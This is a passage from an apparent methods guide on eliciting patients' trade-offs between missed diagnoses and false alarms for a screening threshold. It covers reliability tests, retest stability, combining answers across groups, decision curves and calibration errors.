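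But a patient can reject an implication without rejecting the additive model. The weights may be wrong, for instance because the patient ignored the size of the swings, and a different fixed ratio might be acceptable. The patient may also have misunderstood the hypothetical settings. To investigate, the clinic can ask an exchange question at two points, starting from 60 false alarms and then from 150. If the patient gives about the same ratio both times, the earlier weights were probably the problem. If the patient would add 20 false alarms per miss avoided at the first point but only 5 at the second, no fixed ratio fits their preferences, and the clinic should ask directly about the settings it can run.

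### Learning or steering

A critic could say that feedback creates the agreement it is supposed to test. The patient sees a ratio of 20 and a setting presented as fitting it, and accepts both because disagreeing takes effort and the computer seems reliable. *A Feedback Integrated Web-Based Multi-Criteria Group Decision Support Model for Contractor Selection* (2021) describes a more extreme case. Its tool advises people to reconsider their comparisons and doesn't let them finish until their inconsistency falls below a limit, so everyone who finishes has consistent answers.

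The medical trials don't rule out this worry. In 2021, Witteman and colleagues acknowledged that exercises that show fit may score well partly because they closely resemble the measure of success. In their 2016 review, they could not tell whether showing implications helped people discover a preference or reinforced a choice they would have made anyway. They compare the first possibility to flipping a coin and noticing whether the result disappoints you. The colostomy experiment is less circular because it measured choices against an answer that people had given before the exercise, although some may have remembered that answer and wanted to match it.

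The reply to the critic is that if people construct their preferences while answering, an answer given without feedback still depends on the wording, the starting position of a slider or a misread chart, so leaving out feedback doesn't protect an untouched preference. A patient who revises a ratio of 100 after learning that it leads to 330 false alarms per 1,000 people now has a better-informed preference.

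This reply justifies informing people, but not every change that feedback causes. If people answer differently when they see the same facts in a different order, the order influences their answers. Three precautions help a clinic tell whether people changed their answers because they learned something or because the feedback steered them.

**Randomised feedback.** Suppose the clinic randomly divides 300 patients into three groups. One group sees the errors its setting would produce, with misses listed first. Another sees them with false alarms first, and the third sees no feedback. All three get the same invitation to revise, since the invitation alone may suggest that an answer was wrong. If the typical ratio falls from 40 to 20 in both feedback groups and stays at 40 in the third, the information probably changed people's minds. If it falls to 20 in one feedback group and rises to 60 in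 the other, the order in which the errors were shown influenced their answers.

The clinic asks the question again two weeks later, in a different form and without showing the feedback or the earlier answers. If a patient returns to the original ratio, they may have followed the feedback only while it was on screen. Keeping the revised ratio makes it more likely that they learned something, although they could just be remembering their earlier answer.

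The clinic stores each patient's answer before feedback, the feedback shown, and the revised answer. If it kept only the final answers, it couldn't distinguish patients who were consistent from the start from those who came to agree under pressure from the software. The records also show whether patients move towards the displayed number both when it is higher than their own and when it is lower, which would suggest steering.

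### Reasons, time and discussion

People's reasons can show that a weight doesn't mean what it seems to. In the campus study, one stakeholder gave energy diversity a weight of zero because they thought a more diverse supply would require more technologies and therefore more staff, which they saw as a drawback. Without that explanation, the zero would have looked like indifference. Another gave it a low weight because diverse energy sources were not enough without diverse suppliers. A third declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that the chosen measures didn't allow general statements. The weights alone could not have revealed that all three had a problem with how the researchers had defined the objectives.

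The trial evidence that giving reasons improves answers is weaker. The closest trials tested pros and cons lists. One in the 2021 review, with 30 women, found that participants drew more on their personal values and felt less uncertain, but preferred the same option as before. Another, with 201 women, found no effect on how clear participants were about their values or how well their choices matched those values. A clinic should therefore ask for reasons to find faults in its questions, and not assume that giving reasons makes the ratio more accurate.

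Time to reflect has even less direct support. Witteman and colleagues suggested in 2016 that values may take time to settle, and in one trial in the later review, an exercise reduced regret, but only a year after people had acted on their decision. Neither shows that patients give better answers if they wait a week first. But waiting adds little work for the clinic if it already plans to ask again.

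Discussion can change what people consider important without changing what they intend to do. In a trial with 700 women who had a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, talking about a genetic test made its limits and risks seem more important and its benefits less so, but didn't affect whether the women intended to take it. Among 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress. In a trial with 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding, discussion increased satisfaction and reduced use of a more invasive treatment. Overall, the reviewers concluded that the trials of open discussion did not show strong results.

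These trials concerned each person's own care, whereas a screening threshold applies to everyone. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop for their stakeholders but did not hold one. When they grouped stakeholders by how they ranked the 691 systems, the groups didn't match institutional roles. A clinic that invited one doctor, one patient and one manager might therefore hear less disagreement than exists among its patients alone. It could instead choose participants by their first private answers, then ask everyone again in private after the workshop to distinguish people who changed their minds from those who only stopped arguing.

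## Testing whether the answers can be relied on

After feedback and revision, the clinic has a cost ratio for each patient but doesn't yet know how far to trust those ratios. It can run seven tests, starting with the easiest. If an early test fails, the clinic usually has to deal with the problem before the later tests mean much.

| Test | Passes if | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension questions | The patient answers all of them correctly, after at most one explanation | The display or the description of consequences is unclear |
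| 2. A choice in which one setting is better on both errors | No more patients pick the worse setting than the estimated weights predict | A slip, a misread chart, or a belief that more flags mean better care |
| 3. Repeated questions | The patient gives the same answer when their ratio clearly favours one setting | Inattention, or a wrong estimate of the ratio |
| 4. Changed numbers | Patients accept about twice as many false alarms to avoid twice as many misses | Patients respond to the wording and ignore the numbers |
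| 5. Holdout questions, which the clinic keeps out of the estimate | The patient's own ratio predicts the answers better than one ratio for everyone | The personal estimate adds nothing, or the patient follows a different rule |
| 6. A second form of question | Both forms lead to the same setting | The answer depends on how the clinic asks |
| 7. The same questions two weeks later | The setting stays the same, and answers change no more often than within the first session | The patient has learned something, or has no settled preference |

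These criteria are matters of judgement. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, point out that health researchers have no standard for how many failed checks make a person's answers unacceptable. They recommend treating a failed check as an unexpected answer that needs further inquiry.

### Comprehension and obvious choices

Three questions can check whether a patient has understood the screen: how many ill people setting C misses, how many of the people it flags are healthy, and what happens next to someone it flags. If each question has four possible answers, a person who guesses will get all three right less than 2% of the time. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* reports that people in a pilot misunderstood true-positive and true-negative rates, so the researchers added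 training on denominators and a quiz to check that the training had worked.

Training can itself shift preferences. According to *Guidance or Misdirection?*, practice questions can anchor people on the first numbers they see. A patient whose practice example offered 15 false alarms per miss avoided may later treat 15 as normal. The clinic can vary the practice numbers at random and check whether patients' final ratios change with them.

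For the second test, the clinic might ask patients to choose between setting B, with 10 misses and 60 false alarms, and a worse setting with 20 misses and 150 false alarms. Even attentive people sometimes pick the worse option, and the choice model described earlier predicts how often. With weights of 0.4 for a miss and 0.02 for a false alarm, B's advantage is 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.02 = 5.8, so about 0.3% of patients should choose the worse setting. If that setting had only 12 misses and 80 false alarms, B's advantage would be 1.2 and the expected failure rate 23%.

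Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, compared the actual failure rate with the rate the model predicted for 14 published questions. Depending on the question, between 0% and 21% of people failed by choosing the worse option. Significantly more people failed than predicted on only two questions, and significantly fewer on seven. A pass means little when the estimated weights are close to zero, because the expected failure rate is then close to 50%.

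Nearly half of the 28 studies with such a question excluded people because of it. Tervonen and colleagues object that those people may have weaker number skills, so the remaining sample no longer represents everyone. Other excluded people may have inferred something the question didn't mention, such as that a tool with more flags is more thorough. Ten studies checked whether the exclusions changed their model's results, and none found a change. The clinic should therefore keep these patients in the main analysis and also report the results without them.

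### Repeated questions and changed numbers

A repeated question should come back several questions later with the two settings on opposite sides, and it has to be easy for that patient. With the weights above, a patient chooses C over B about 65% of the time, so two answers to that question would differ 46% of the time even if the patient paid full attention. The same patient chooses B over A 96% of the time, so a changed answer there is a better sign of inattention. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* makes the general point that changing an answer to a repeated question doesn't violate the theory behind choice experiments. In the 55 data sets that researchers contributed to *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, repeated questions had the highest failure rate of any test.

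Repeating one easy question and including one with an obviously better option can't reliably identify careless respondents. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas reached this conclusion in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* after testing both checks in four new surveys. Root likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to a person's answers, did better in all but one scenario. Someone who answers two-option questions at random should score no better than about 0.5. But people who answer carefully by a rule that the model doesn't contain also score low, so the clinic should ask low scorers how they decided before discarding their answers.

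To test whether patients' answers depend on the number of misses in an exchange question, the clinic can ask a random half of them how many extra false alarms they would accept to avoid 6 misses, and ask the other half how many they would accept to avoid 3. If patients would accept 20 false alarms per miss avoided, the first half should answer 120 and the second 60. If both halves answer 72, the ratios are 12 and 24, and the clinic's choice between settings B and C depends on which version it asks. The first answer can reasonably be somewhat less than double the second, because 120 extra follow-ups strain a clinic more than 60 do.

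*Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports a partial failure of this kind. People said whether they would want a cancer test at different levels of risk, then how much they would pay for it. For colorectal cancer, the yes-or-no answers followed the level of risk, but the amounts they would pay did not.

### What the agreement score measures

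Ali and colleagues tested metric elicitation by adding a holdout set of 15 random comparisons after their search. Four of the ten participants scored 13 out of 15, or 87%.

Fifteen questions are too few to judge one person's estimate. A score of 13 out of 15 has a 95% interval of about 62% to 96%, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 80%.

Many random pairs are also easy to answer. The invented tool in the search example misses 500*t*² people and raises 500(1 − *t*)² false alarms at threshold *t*. With this tool, a person prefers whichever of two thresholds is closer to their best one. Two people whose best thresholds are *a* and *b*, with *a* below *b* and neither above 0.5, disagree about a pair only if its midpoint lies between *a* and *b*. If the pair's thresholds are picked at random, this happens with probability 2(*b*² − *a*²).

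| Person's true ratio | Rule used to predict the answers | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A ratio of 6.1, the result of one misread chart | 98% |
| 10 | Always choose the setting with fewer misses | 98% |
| 31 | A ratio of 7 | 97% |
| 2 | A ratio of 7 | 81% |

A wrong ratio can therefore score almost perfectly. On this tool, a ratio of 7 for everyone would give the same answer on 95% of pairs, on average, as the ten weights that Ali and colleagues estimated. Their personal estimates predicted 136 of the 150 real answers, or 91%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because real people make mistakes and the cancer tool had different error rates. Still, the 91% is no evidence that the personal estimates predicted answers better than one ratio for everyone would have.

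All 15 questions also used the same charts and wording as the search, so they tested whether participants were consistent. A participant who mistook false alarms for misses throughout would have answered consistently and earned a high score for an inverted ratio. Testing validity, or whether the ratio reflects the person's view of the errors, takes a different kind of evidence.

### Building harder holdout questions

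The most informative holdout questions compare two settings that the patient should find about equally good, according to the estimate. For a patient with an estimated ratio of 20 false alarms per miss avoided, the clinic can build four pairs of settings in which the second setting avoids 6 more misses than the first but adds 60, 84, 168 or 240 false alarms. These are 10, 14, 28 and 40 false alarms per miss avoided, or 0.5, 0.7, 1.4 and 2 times the estimate. If the estimate is right, the patient should accept the first two exchanges and refuse the other two.

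On this set, someone who always wants the fewest misses accepts all four, and someone who wants the fewest total errors refuses all four, so each of these simple rules predicts only half of the expected answers. A patient who accepts all four probably has a ratio above 40, while failures in both directions suggest slips, close calls or a different rule. Adding four pairs with the same proportions but only 4 misses avoided would bring the set to eight without repeating any numbers.

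Even a correct ratio won't predict every answer to questions this close. The clinic can estimate the best possible score by asking some of the questions twice. If patients give the same answer both times in 80% of cases, they give their usual answer about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. No prediction can be expected to match more than about 89% of their answers.

Each patient's personal ratio should be compared with a common ratio, such as the median of the other patients' ratios. Suppose 40 patients answer eight questions each, and the personal and common ratios give different predictions for 120 of the 320 answers. If the personal ratios are right in 84 of those cases, their success rate is 70%, compared with the 50% expected if both predicted equally well. The 95% interval is about 61% to 77%, though the true interval is somewhat wider because each patient supplies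 several answers. Measuring accuracy for a single patient to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 questions, so the clinic should judge the method on the whole group.

Predicting the group's total is a weaker test. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, a model predicted the share of students who would choose a particular clinic to within six percentage points. A model can do that and still be wrong about many individuals if its mistakes cancel out.

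### A second form and a second date

An exchange question can check the result of pairwise comparisons. The test passes if both methods lead to the same setting, even if they give different ratios, such as 18 and 30. If they lead to different settings, the clinic should report the conflict, even if the patient later resolves it.

Asking the same question again after two weeks tests whether people's answers are stable. Choices tend to be more stable than exact numbers. In the cancer-testing survey, 47 of 48 people gave the same yes-or-no answer the second time, but only 25 of 43 chose the same payment band and 14 of 42 named the same amount. Part of this difference arises because almost everyone wanted the test at every level of risk. When 95% of people say yes, two unrelated sets of answers agree about 90% of the time by chance.

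Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value this difference could have. Suppose 70% of patients end up at C and 30% at B on both dates, and 79% get the same setting twice. Chance would produce 58% agreement (0.7² + 0.3²), so kappa is (79 − 58)/(100 − 58) = 0.5. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, which used kappa for a retest after three months, classes values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

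Averages can stay the same while individuals change their minds. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* describes a retest in which 21 people valued health states again after three to four weeks. The average values barely moved and everyone ranked the same state highest, but six people swapped the two worst states. A threshold may also stay in use for years, so the clinic could ask a sample of patients again every year. Van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) used this design in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, asking 909 dental patients at four points over three years.

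### How often moral choices change

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session showed 60 pairs of imaginary patients, and people chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features changed at random to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers chose three that they expected nearly everyone to agree on and three that they expected to divide people. They analysed the responses of people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

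In the second experiment, people gave their most frequent answer at least 99% of the time for uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated pair. These figures make people look more consistent than a retest would. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time. And because the measure counts whichever answer was more frequent, someone who answered a pair at random 20 times would score 59% on average.

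People changed their answers to a controversial pair more often when the two patients' scores were close (the rank correlation between score gap and stability was 0.54). The researchers calculated these scores from estimates of how much weight each person gave to each feature. Answers that departed from the usual one also took longer, on one pair an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1, which fits difficulty better than haste. The number of features that differed didn't explain the changes, since one uncontroversial pair differed in five features, as the controversial ones did, and people were 99% stable on it. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the changes.

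Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. When simulated people followed fixed rules perfectly, two models of the same person agreed on 89%. Limited data and an imperfect model therefore lowered agreement by about 11 percentage points even without any change in how people decided. Such changes probably account for most of the further 9-point drop among real participants.

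Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on grave matters shouldn't rest on studies that ask participants only once. Their own samples were small and drawn mostly from the United States, and the participants had no stake in the outcome.

In the later experiment with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more features to decide were less stable. They also divided participants by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models stayed the same. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were stable in neither way than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the group stable in neither way, models trained on one session also became significantly worse at predicting later answers in three of four tests.

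Interviews have uncovered reasoning that such models don't capture. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their kidney choices. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought survival on dialysis became uncertain. Several ignored small differences to simplify the decision. Four people changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. A clinic could interview a few patients after the holdout questions to find out whether they applied similar cut-offs to misses.

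### Error, learning and ambivalence

Three patients might each choose C over B in seven out of ten repetitions of the question. One always prefers C but sometimes misreads the screen. Another chose B the first three times, then thought about the consequences of a late diagnosis and chose C every time after that. The third sees good reasons for both and keeps switching between them.

The choice model gives the same estimate for the patient who slips, the one who changed their mind and the one who is torn, because each chose C seven times out of ten and the model ignores the order of the answers. It estimates a 70% chance of choosing C for each patient, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(7/3), or 0.85. Its noise parameter, which sets how often people depart from the option with the higher score, covers slips, changes of mind and ambivalence alike. The estimate therefore doesn't show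 that the patient who changed their mind now has a firm preference, or that the torn patient has none.

Other evidence can separate them:

- **Random error** also affects easy questions. A patient who misreads the screen will sometimes choose a setting that is worse on both errors, and will usually correct the answer on seeing it again.
- **Learning** has a direction. Later answers agree with each other, and the patient prefers the later one when the clinic shows both, often with a reason.
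- **Ambivalence** shows up mainly on close questions. The patient answers slowly, stands by neither answer and may remain torn even after a small improvement to one setting.

The time between repeated questions also helps separate errors from real changes in preference. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* compared ranking with questions in which people pick the best and worst items from a set. The researchers asked about life values, which normally change over years, and repeated the questions within minutes, so a changed answer was almost certainly an error. At the clinic, changes within one session would likewise come mostly from slips and close calls. If 10% of answers change within the session and 22% change over two weeks, the other 12 percentage points probably reflect something that happened between sessions, although patients may also have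 changed fewer answers within the first session because they remembered them.

Choices alone may not show which answers to rely on. In the experiment with 404 people, some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had grown tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Tiredness would be a reason to use their earlier answers, while a clearer sense of what mattered would be a reason to use the later ones. The clinic should therefore ask patients why an answer changed, and record "I made a mistake", "I see it differently now" and "I can't decide" separately.

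### Imagined choices and real ones

Every answer so far concerns imaginary errors. People may say in an interface that they would accept a biopsy but refuse a real one, a gap that researchers call hypothetical bias.

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people did. The predictions identified 89% of those who took up a treatment or service (95% interval 77% to 95%), but only 52% of those who declined it (32% to 72%). If 75 of 100 people accept a test, such a model would predict that about 79 do. That total is close, but the model is wrong about roughly half of the people who refuse. Predictions identified acceptance better for prevention than for treatment. ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare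 Decisions?* (2019), an announcement from a health economics society, reports successful predictions of flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening.

These studies compared stated and real decisions about people's own care. They did not ask anyone to choose how many other people a tool should miss, so they leave open whether imagined stakes raise or lower a cost ratio. A clinic can't stage missed diagnoses to find out, but it can make four checks:

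1. **Later behaviour.** The clinic can see whether patients who accepted many false alarms in the survey attend follow-up when the tool really flags them. This tests their tolerance of a false alarm, though not their view of a miss.
2. **Experience.** It can compare the ratios of people who have had a false alarm or a late diagnosis with those of similar people who have had neither. The experience may have changed their preferences as well as informed them.
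3. **Real consequences for the answer.** It can tell a random half of its patients, truthfully, that their answers will help to set next year's threshold. If their ratios differ from those of the other half, the stakes matter.
4. **Past cases.** It can run the tool on last year's records at the chosen setting and show patients anonymous accounts of the people it would have missed or wrongly flagged, with the same amount of detail for both errors.

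A moderation team can go further and test the answers in practice, because it can restore a wrongly removed post. It could let moderators work for a month at the setting they chose, then ask whether they want to keep it. If they do, that wouldn't show that patients' answers about cancer are equally reliable.

### What a study should report

Researchers already have general checklists for preference studies. *Stated preferences of adolescents and young adults for sexual and reproductive health*, a review of 20 choice experiments, applied two of them and found that several studies explained their design or analysis in too little detail. A study that elicits error trade-offs should report at least the following:

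1. How many people started, finished and remained in the analysis, and why the others dropped out. In the kidney experiment, 1,410 people took part and the main results cover 404.
2. The exact screens, including the base rate, the consequences of each error, the order of the options and any starting values.
3. How the software chose the questions, and the formula that turned answers into a ratio.
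4. The result of each of the seven tests, or a statement that the researchers did not run it, with the main findings both with and without the people who failed.
5. Holdout accuracy with its interval, how close the questions were to the estimated ratio, and the score of one common ratio on the same questions.
6. The spread of ratios across people, the uncertainty for each person, and the number of people whose answers fit no single ratio.
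7. Ties, "I don't know" answers, and answers before and after any feedback.
8. The time until the retest, the share of people whose setting changed, and the agreement expected by chance.
9. Whether the choices were imaginary, and what people believed would happen with their answers.

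## Turning the answers into a system setting

The clinic now has a tested cost ratio for each patient, but the tool needs a threshold. If everyone will share one threshold, the clinic must decide whose ratios to use and how to combine them. It must also check that the threshold formula, 1 / (1 + *R*), gives the right setting for the tool it runs.

### Whose answers to use

At the clinic, patients can be harmed by either error, doctors and nurses follow up on the flags, and managers answer for the results. Elsewhere, the two errors can harm different people. In Philadelphia, a false alarm meant closer supervision for someone on probation, while a miss could mean the death of a stranger. People who can be harmed by only one of the errors have a reason to play down the other, so a sample of "the people affected" has to include people at risk from each.

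These groups sometimes answer differently. In *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, the rate of correct negative results, which falls as false alarms rise, accounted for 32.8% of the total importance for people eligible for screening but 9.1% for physicians. Such shares can show a difference between groups that saw the same ranges, but they don't give a cost ratio. The people eligible for screening, who would need a colonoscopy after a false alarm, seem to have cared more than physicians about avoiding false alarms.

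The gap was much smaller in *Preferences of Pregnant Women and Healthcare Professionals on First‐Trimester Ultrasound Screening*. Pregnant women gave almost equal importance to the share of anomalies found and the false-alarm rate, while doctors and primary care professionals gave the share found about 1.15 times as much importance as the false-alarm rate.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* describes a choice experiment on bowel scans in which both patients and professionals put finding disease first. On average, they would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, but only 6 to find one more polyp. This difference was larger than the one between patients and professionals, and a clinic that asked about "misses" in general would have overlooked it, however carefully it chose its respondents.

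Doctors also make poor stand-ins for patients, so the clinic has to ask patients directly if it wants their views. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* mentions its authors' own study, in which physicians often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it.

The clinic should decide how much weight to give each group before it sees any answers, because anyone who has seen them can work out which weights would produce the setting they already favour.

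### A charity that let models vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, combined the views of several groups at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how to trade need against driving distance. The problem of combining people's answers is the same as it would be if they had weighed false alarms against misses.

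The 23 participants were 3 staff members, 8 recipient organisations, 6 volunteer drivers (one of them a couple who took part together) and 6 donors. Each answered 40 to 50 random comparisons between two possible recipients, described by factors such as poverty rate and travel time. Software then fitted a model to each participant's answers, and participants could write a scoring rule of their own. The 15 who completed every session saw the fitted model and their own rule without being told which was which, along with cases where the two disagreed. They then chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

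One participant kept his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than single cases. A staff member stressed travel time in her comparisons, but her written rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives a recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it. All but one participant thought a group's share of the votes should depend on its role. On average they gave staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group divided its votes evenly among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation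 3 and each donor fewer than 2.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients that received the least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the staff's decisions, and the median distance fell from 6.2 miles to 5.5. The simulation included only some of the constraints that staff had faced, so the gains might be smaller in practice. Participants said the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. The participants were self-selected and nearly all white, and the people who eat the food did not take part.

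A vote also limits people to the options on the list. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and adding up individual preferences is therefore not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For example, a patient who ranks four settings has no say in whether the clinic uses the tool at all.

The choice of which settings to list can even change the winner. Suppose three patients have a ratio of 10 and rank the clinic's settings B, C, A, D, while two have a ratio of 40 and rank them C, D, B, A. The Borda rule gives C 12 points and B 11, so C wins. If the clinic drops D, which nobody ranked first, B wins by 8 points to 7.

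### Ten ratios and one threshold

Ten people tried the cancer interface built by Ali and colleagues. Their final weights on correct passes were 0.125, 0.141, 0.125, 0.141, 0.328, 0.031, 0.031, 0.359, 0.125 and 0.141. Each weight is also that person's best threshold. The table combines the weights in four ways and shows the errors each combination would produce with the invented tool from the search example.

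| Rule | Threshold | Cost ratio | Misses per 1,000 people | False alarms per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the cost ratios | 0.087 | 10.5 | 4 | 417 |
| Take the median weight | 0.133 | 6.5 | 9 | 376 |
| Average the weights | 0.155 | 5.5 | 12 | 357 |
| Average the inverse ratios | 0.169 | 4.9 | 14 | 345 |

Averaging the ratios treats a false alarm as equally bad for everyone and lets the badness of a miss vary. The two people with a ratio of 31 then contribute 62 of the total of 105, so they largely determine the result. The last rule treats a miss as equally bad for everyone and averages how bad a false alarm is by comparison, which gives most influence to the two people who mind false alarms most. Both rows use the same answers from the ten people, so the threshold almost doubles only because of the choice of unit, which nobody asked them about.

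Averaging the weights avoids choosing one error as the unit, but it assumes that each person has the same total concern to divide between a miss and a false alarm. This assumption is also a convention, since some people may care more about both errors than others do.

No other threshold would beat the median in a majority vote, because each person's preference has a single peak. But the median doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so the two people with a ratio of 31 would have had no more influence with a ratio of 3,000.

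How much an extreme answer changes the threshold depends on the rule used to combine answers. If one of the people with a ratio of 31 had answered 10,000, as many women did in the mammography survey, the average ratio would be about 1,007 and the threshold would be 0.001. The average weight would fall only from 0.155 to 0.152, and the median would stay the same. The median is the safer default when some answers may express general support for screening.

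The choice of rule hardly matters for the clinic's four settings. Six of the ten people would choose B, two A and two C. All four rules lead to B, and so does the Borda rule, with 24 points for B, 18 for A, 14 for C and 4 for D. The exception arises because the search only narrowed the two highest ratios to between 20 and 63. If both were 63, the average ratio would be about 17, which leads to C.

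The clinic can therefore report that six in ten people had ratios between 4 and 15 and that B wins under most rules. It should report a range instead of a single ratio when reasonable rules lead to different settings or the answers form two clusters. If half the patients had a ratio of 3 and half had a ratio of 25, averaging their weights would give a ratio of about 6 and lead to B, although B was nobody's first choice. B might be fair, but the managers should know that it is a compromise.

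Some tools can use each person's own threshold instead of a shared setting. The clinic could flag a patient with a ratio of 31 at any risk above 3.1% and one with a ratio of 1.8 only above 36%. Individual thresholds suit decisions in which the same person bears the consequences of both errors, provided the clinic has enough follow-up appointments and a default for people who prefer not to answer. They don't suit a moderation filter, because one person's threshold would determine what everyone else can post. They also don't suit a probation department, because the person under supervision doesn't bear the consequences of a miss.

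### Choosing a tool without agreeing on a ratio

A range of ratios may be enough when the clinic is choosing between tools. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares tools by their net benefit:

net benefit = hits/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of people and *t* is the threshold. The last factor equals 1/*R*, so with a ratio of 10, ten false alarms cancel one hit. Setting B has 40 hits and 60 false alarms per 1,000 people, and its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.006 = 0.034. That is as good as finding 34 ill people per 1,000 without a single false alarm. For any one ratio, net benefit ranks the settings in the same order as total cost.

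A decision curve plots this figure over a range of thresholds, next to the results of flagging everyone and flagging no one. Suppose a company offers the clinic a blood test that finds 48 of the 50 ill people and raises 200 false alarms. In hits per 1,000 people, the net benefits are:

| | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool at its best setting | 28.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
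| Blood test | 8.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 43.0 |
| Flag everyone | −140.0 | −45.0 | 2.5 | 26.3 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If patients' ratios run from 5 to 20, the clinic can keep its current tool without choosing a single ratio, because the blood test is better only above 25. If the range extended to 40, it would not settle which of the two to use.

Net benefit can also include the burden of the test. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests asking how many people one would be willing to test to find a single case if the test were perfect. If the clinic answers 1,000, it subtracts 1/1,000 from the test's net benefit, or one hit per 1,000 people. At a ratio of 40, this lowers the blood test's net benefit to 42.0, just below the current tool's.

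In their invented prostate biopsy example, a prediction model is the best option at thresholds from about 3% to 20%, or ratios from about 32 down to 4. Only doctors or patients who worry even more about missing a cancer, with ratios above about 32, should skip the model and go straight to a biopsy.

Researchers often choose the range of thresholds themselves. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20% for predicting bleeding after tonsil operations. The lower limit had to exceed the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, and the upper limit had to be low enough that ignoring the risk would still be reasonable. But the bleeding rate doesn't measure how bad it is to miss a case. A patient with a ratio of 50 has a threshold of 2%, which is below this range. Elicited ratios would be a better basis for the range.

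### When the formula gives the wrong setting

The formula needs correct probabilities. Suppose the clinic's tool ranks people as well as before but reports only a third of their true risk:

| Group | People | Ill | True risk | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at A | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Added at B | 50 | 10 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Added at C | 96 | 6 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Added at D | 183 | 3 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
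| Not flagged at any setting | 621 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With a ratio of 10, the threshold is 9.1%. The tool should flag the first two groups (setting B), but it flags only the first (setting A). The clinic therefore has 20 misses instead of 10, and the weighted error total rises from 160 to 220. The area under the ROC curve would not reveal this, since the ranking hasn't changed. Vickers and colleagues make the same point by dividing a model's predictions by 10. A man with a 40% risk of dangerous prostate cancer then hears that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy.

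The clinic can correct the reported risks by comparing them with outcomes. It can also avoid the formula by choosing B from the error counts and setting the cut-off anywhere between 2.1% and 6.7% on the tool's own scale. This second method works even if the tool is miscalibrated, as long as the counts come from people like those the tool will screen.

A changed base rate breaks that condition. If the share of ill people falls from 5% to 1% and the tool still scores ill and healthy people as it did before, each person's odds of being ill fall to about 0.19 of their former value. The probability of illness in the second group drops from 20% to 4.6%. For someone with a ratio of 20 and a threshold of 4.8%, the right setting therefore moves from C to A. That person's view of the errors hasn't changed, so the clinic should recalculate the probabilities rather than ask for a new ratio. If the people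 being screened now also have milder disease, this correction fails, and the clinic has to count the errors again.

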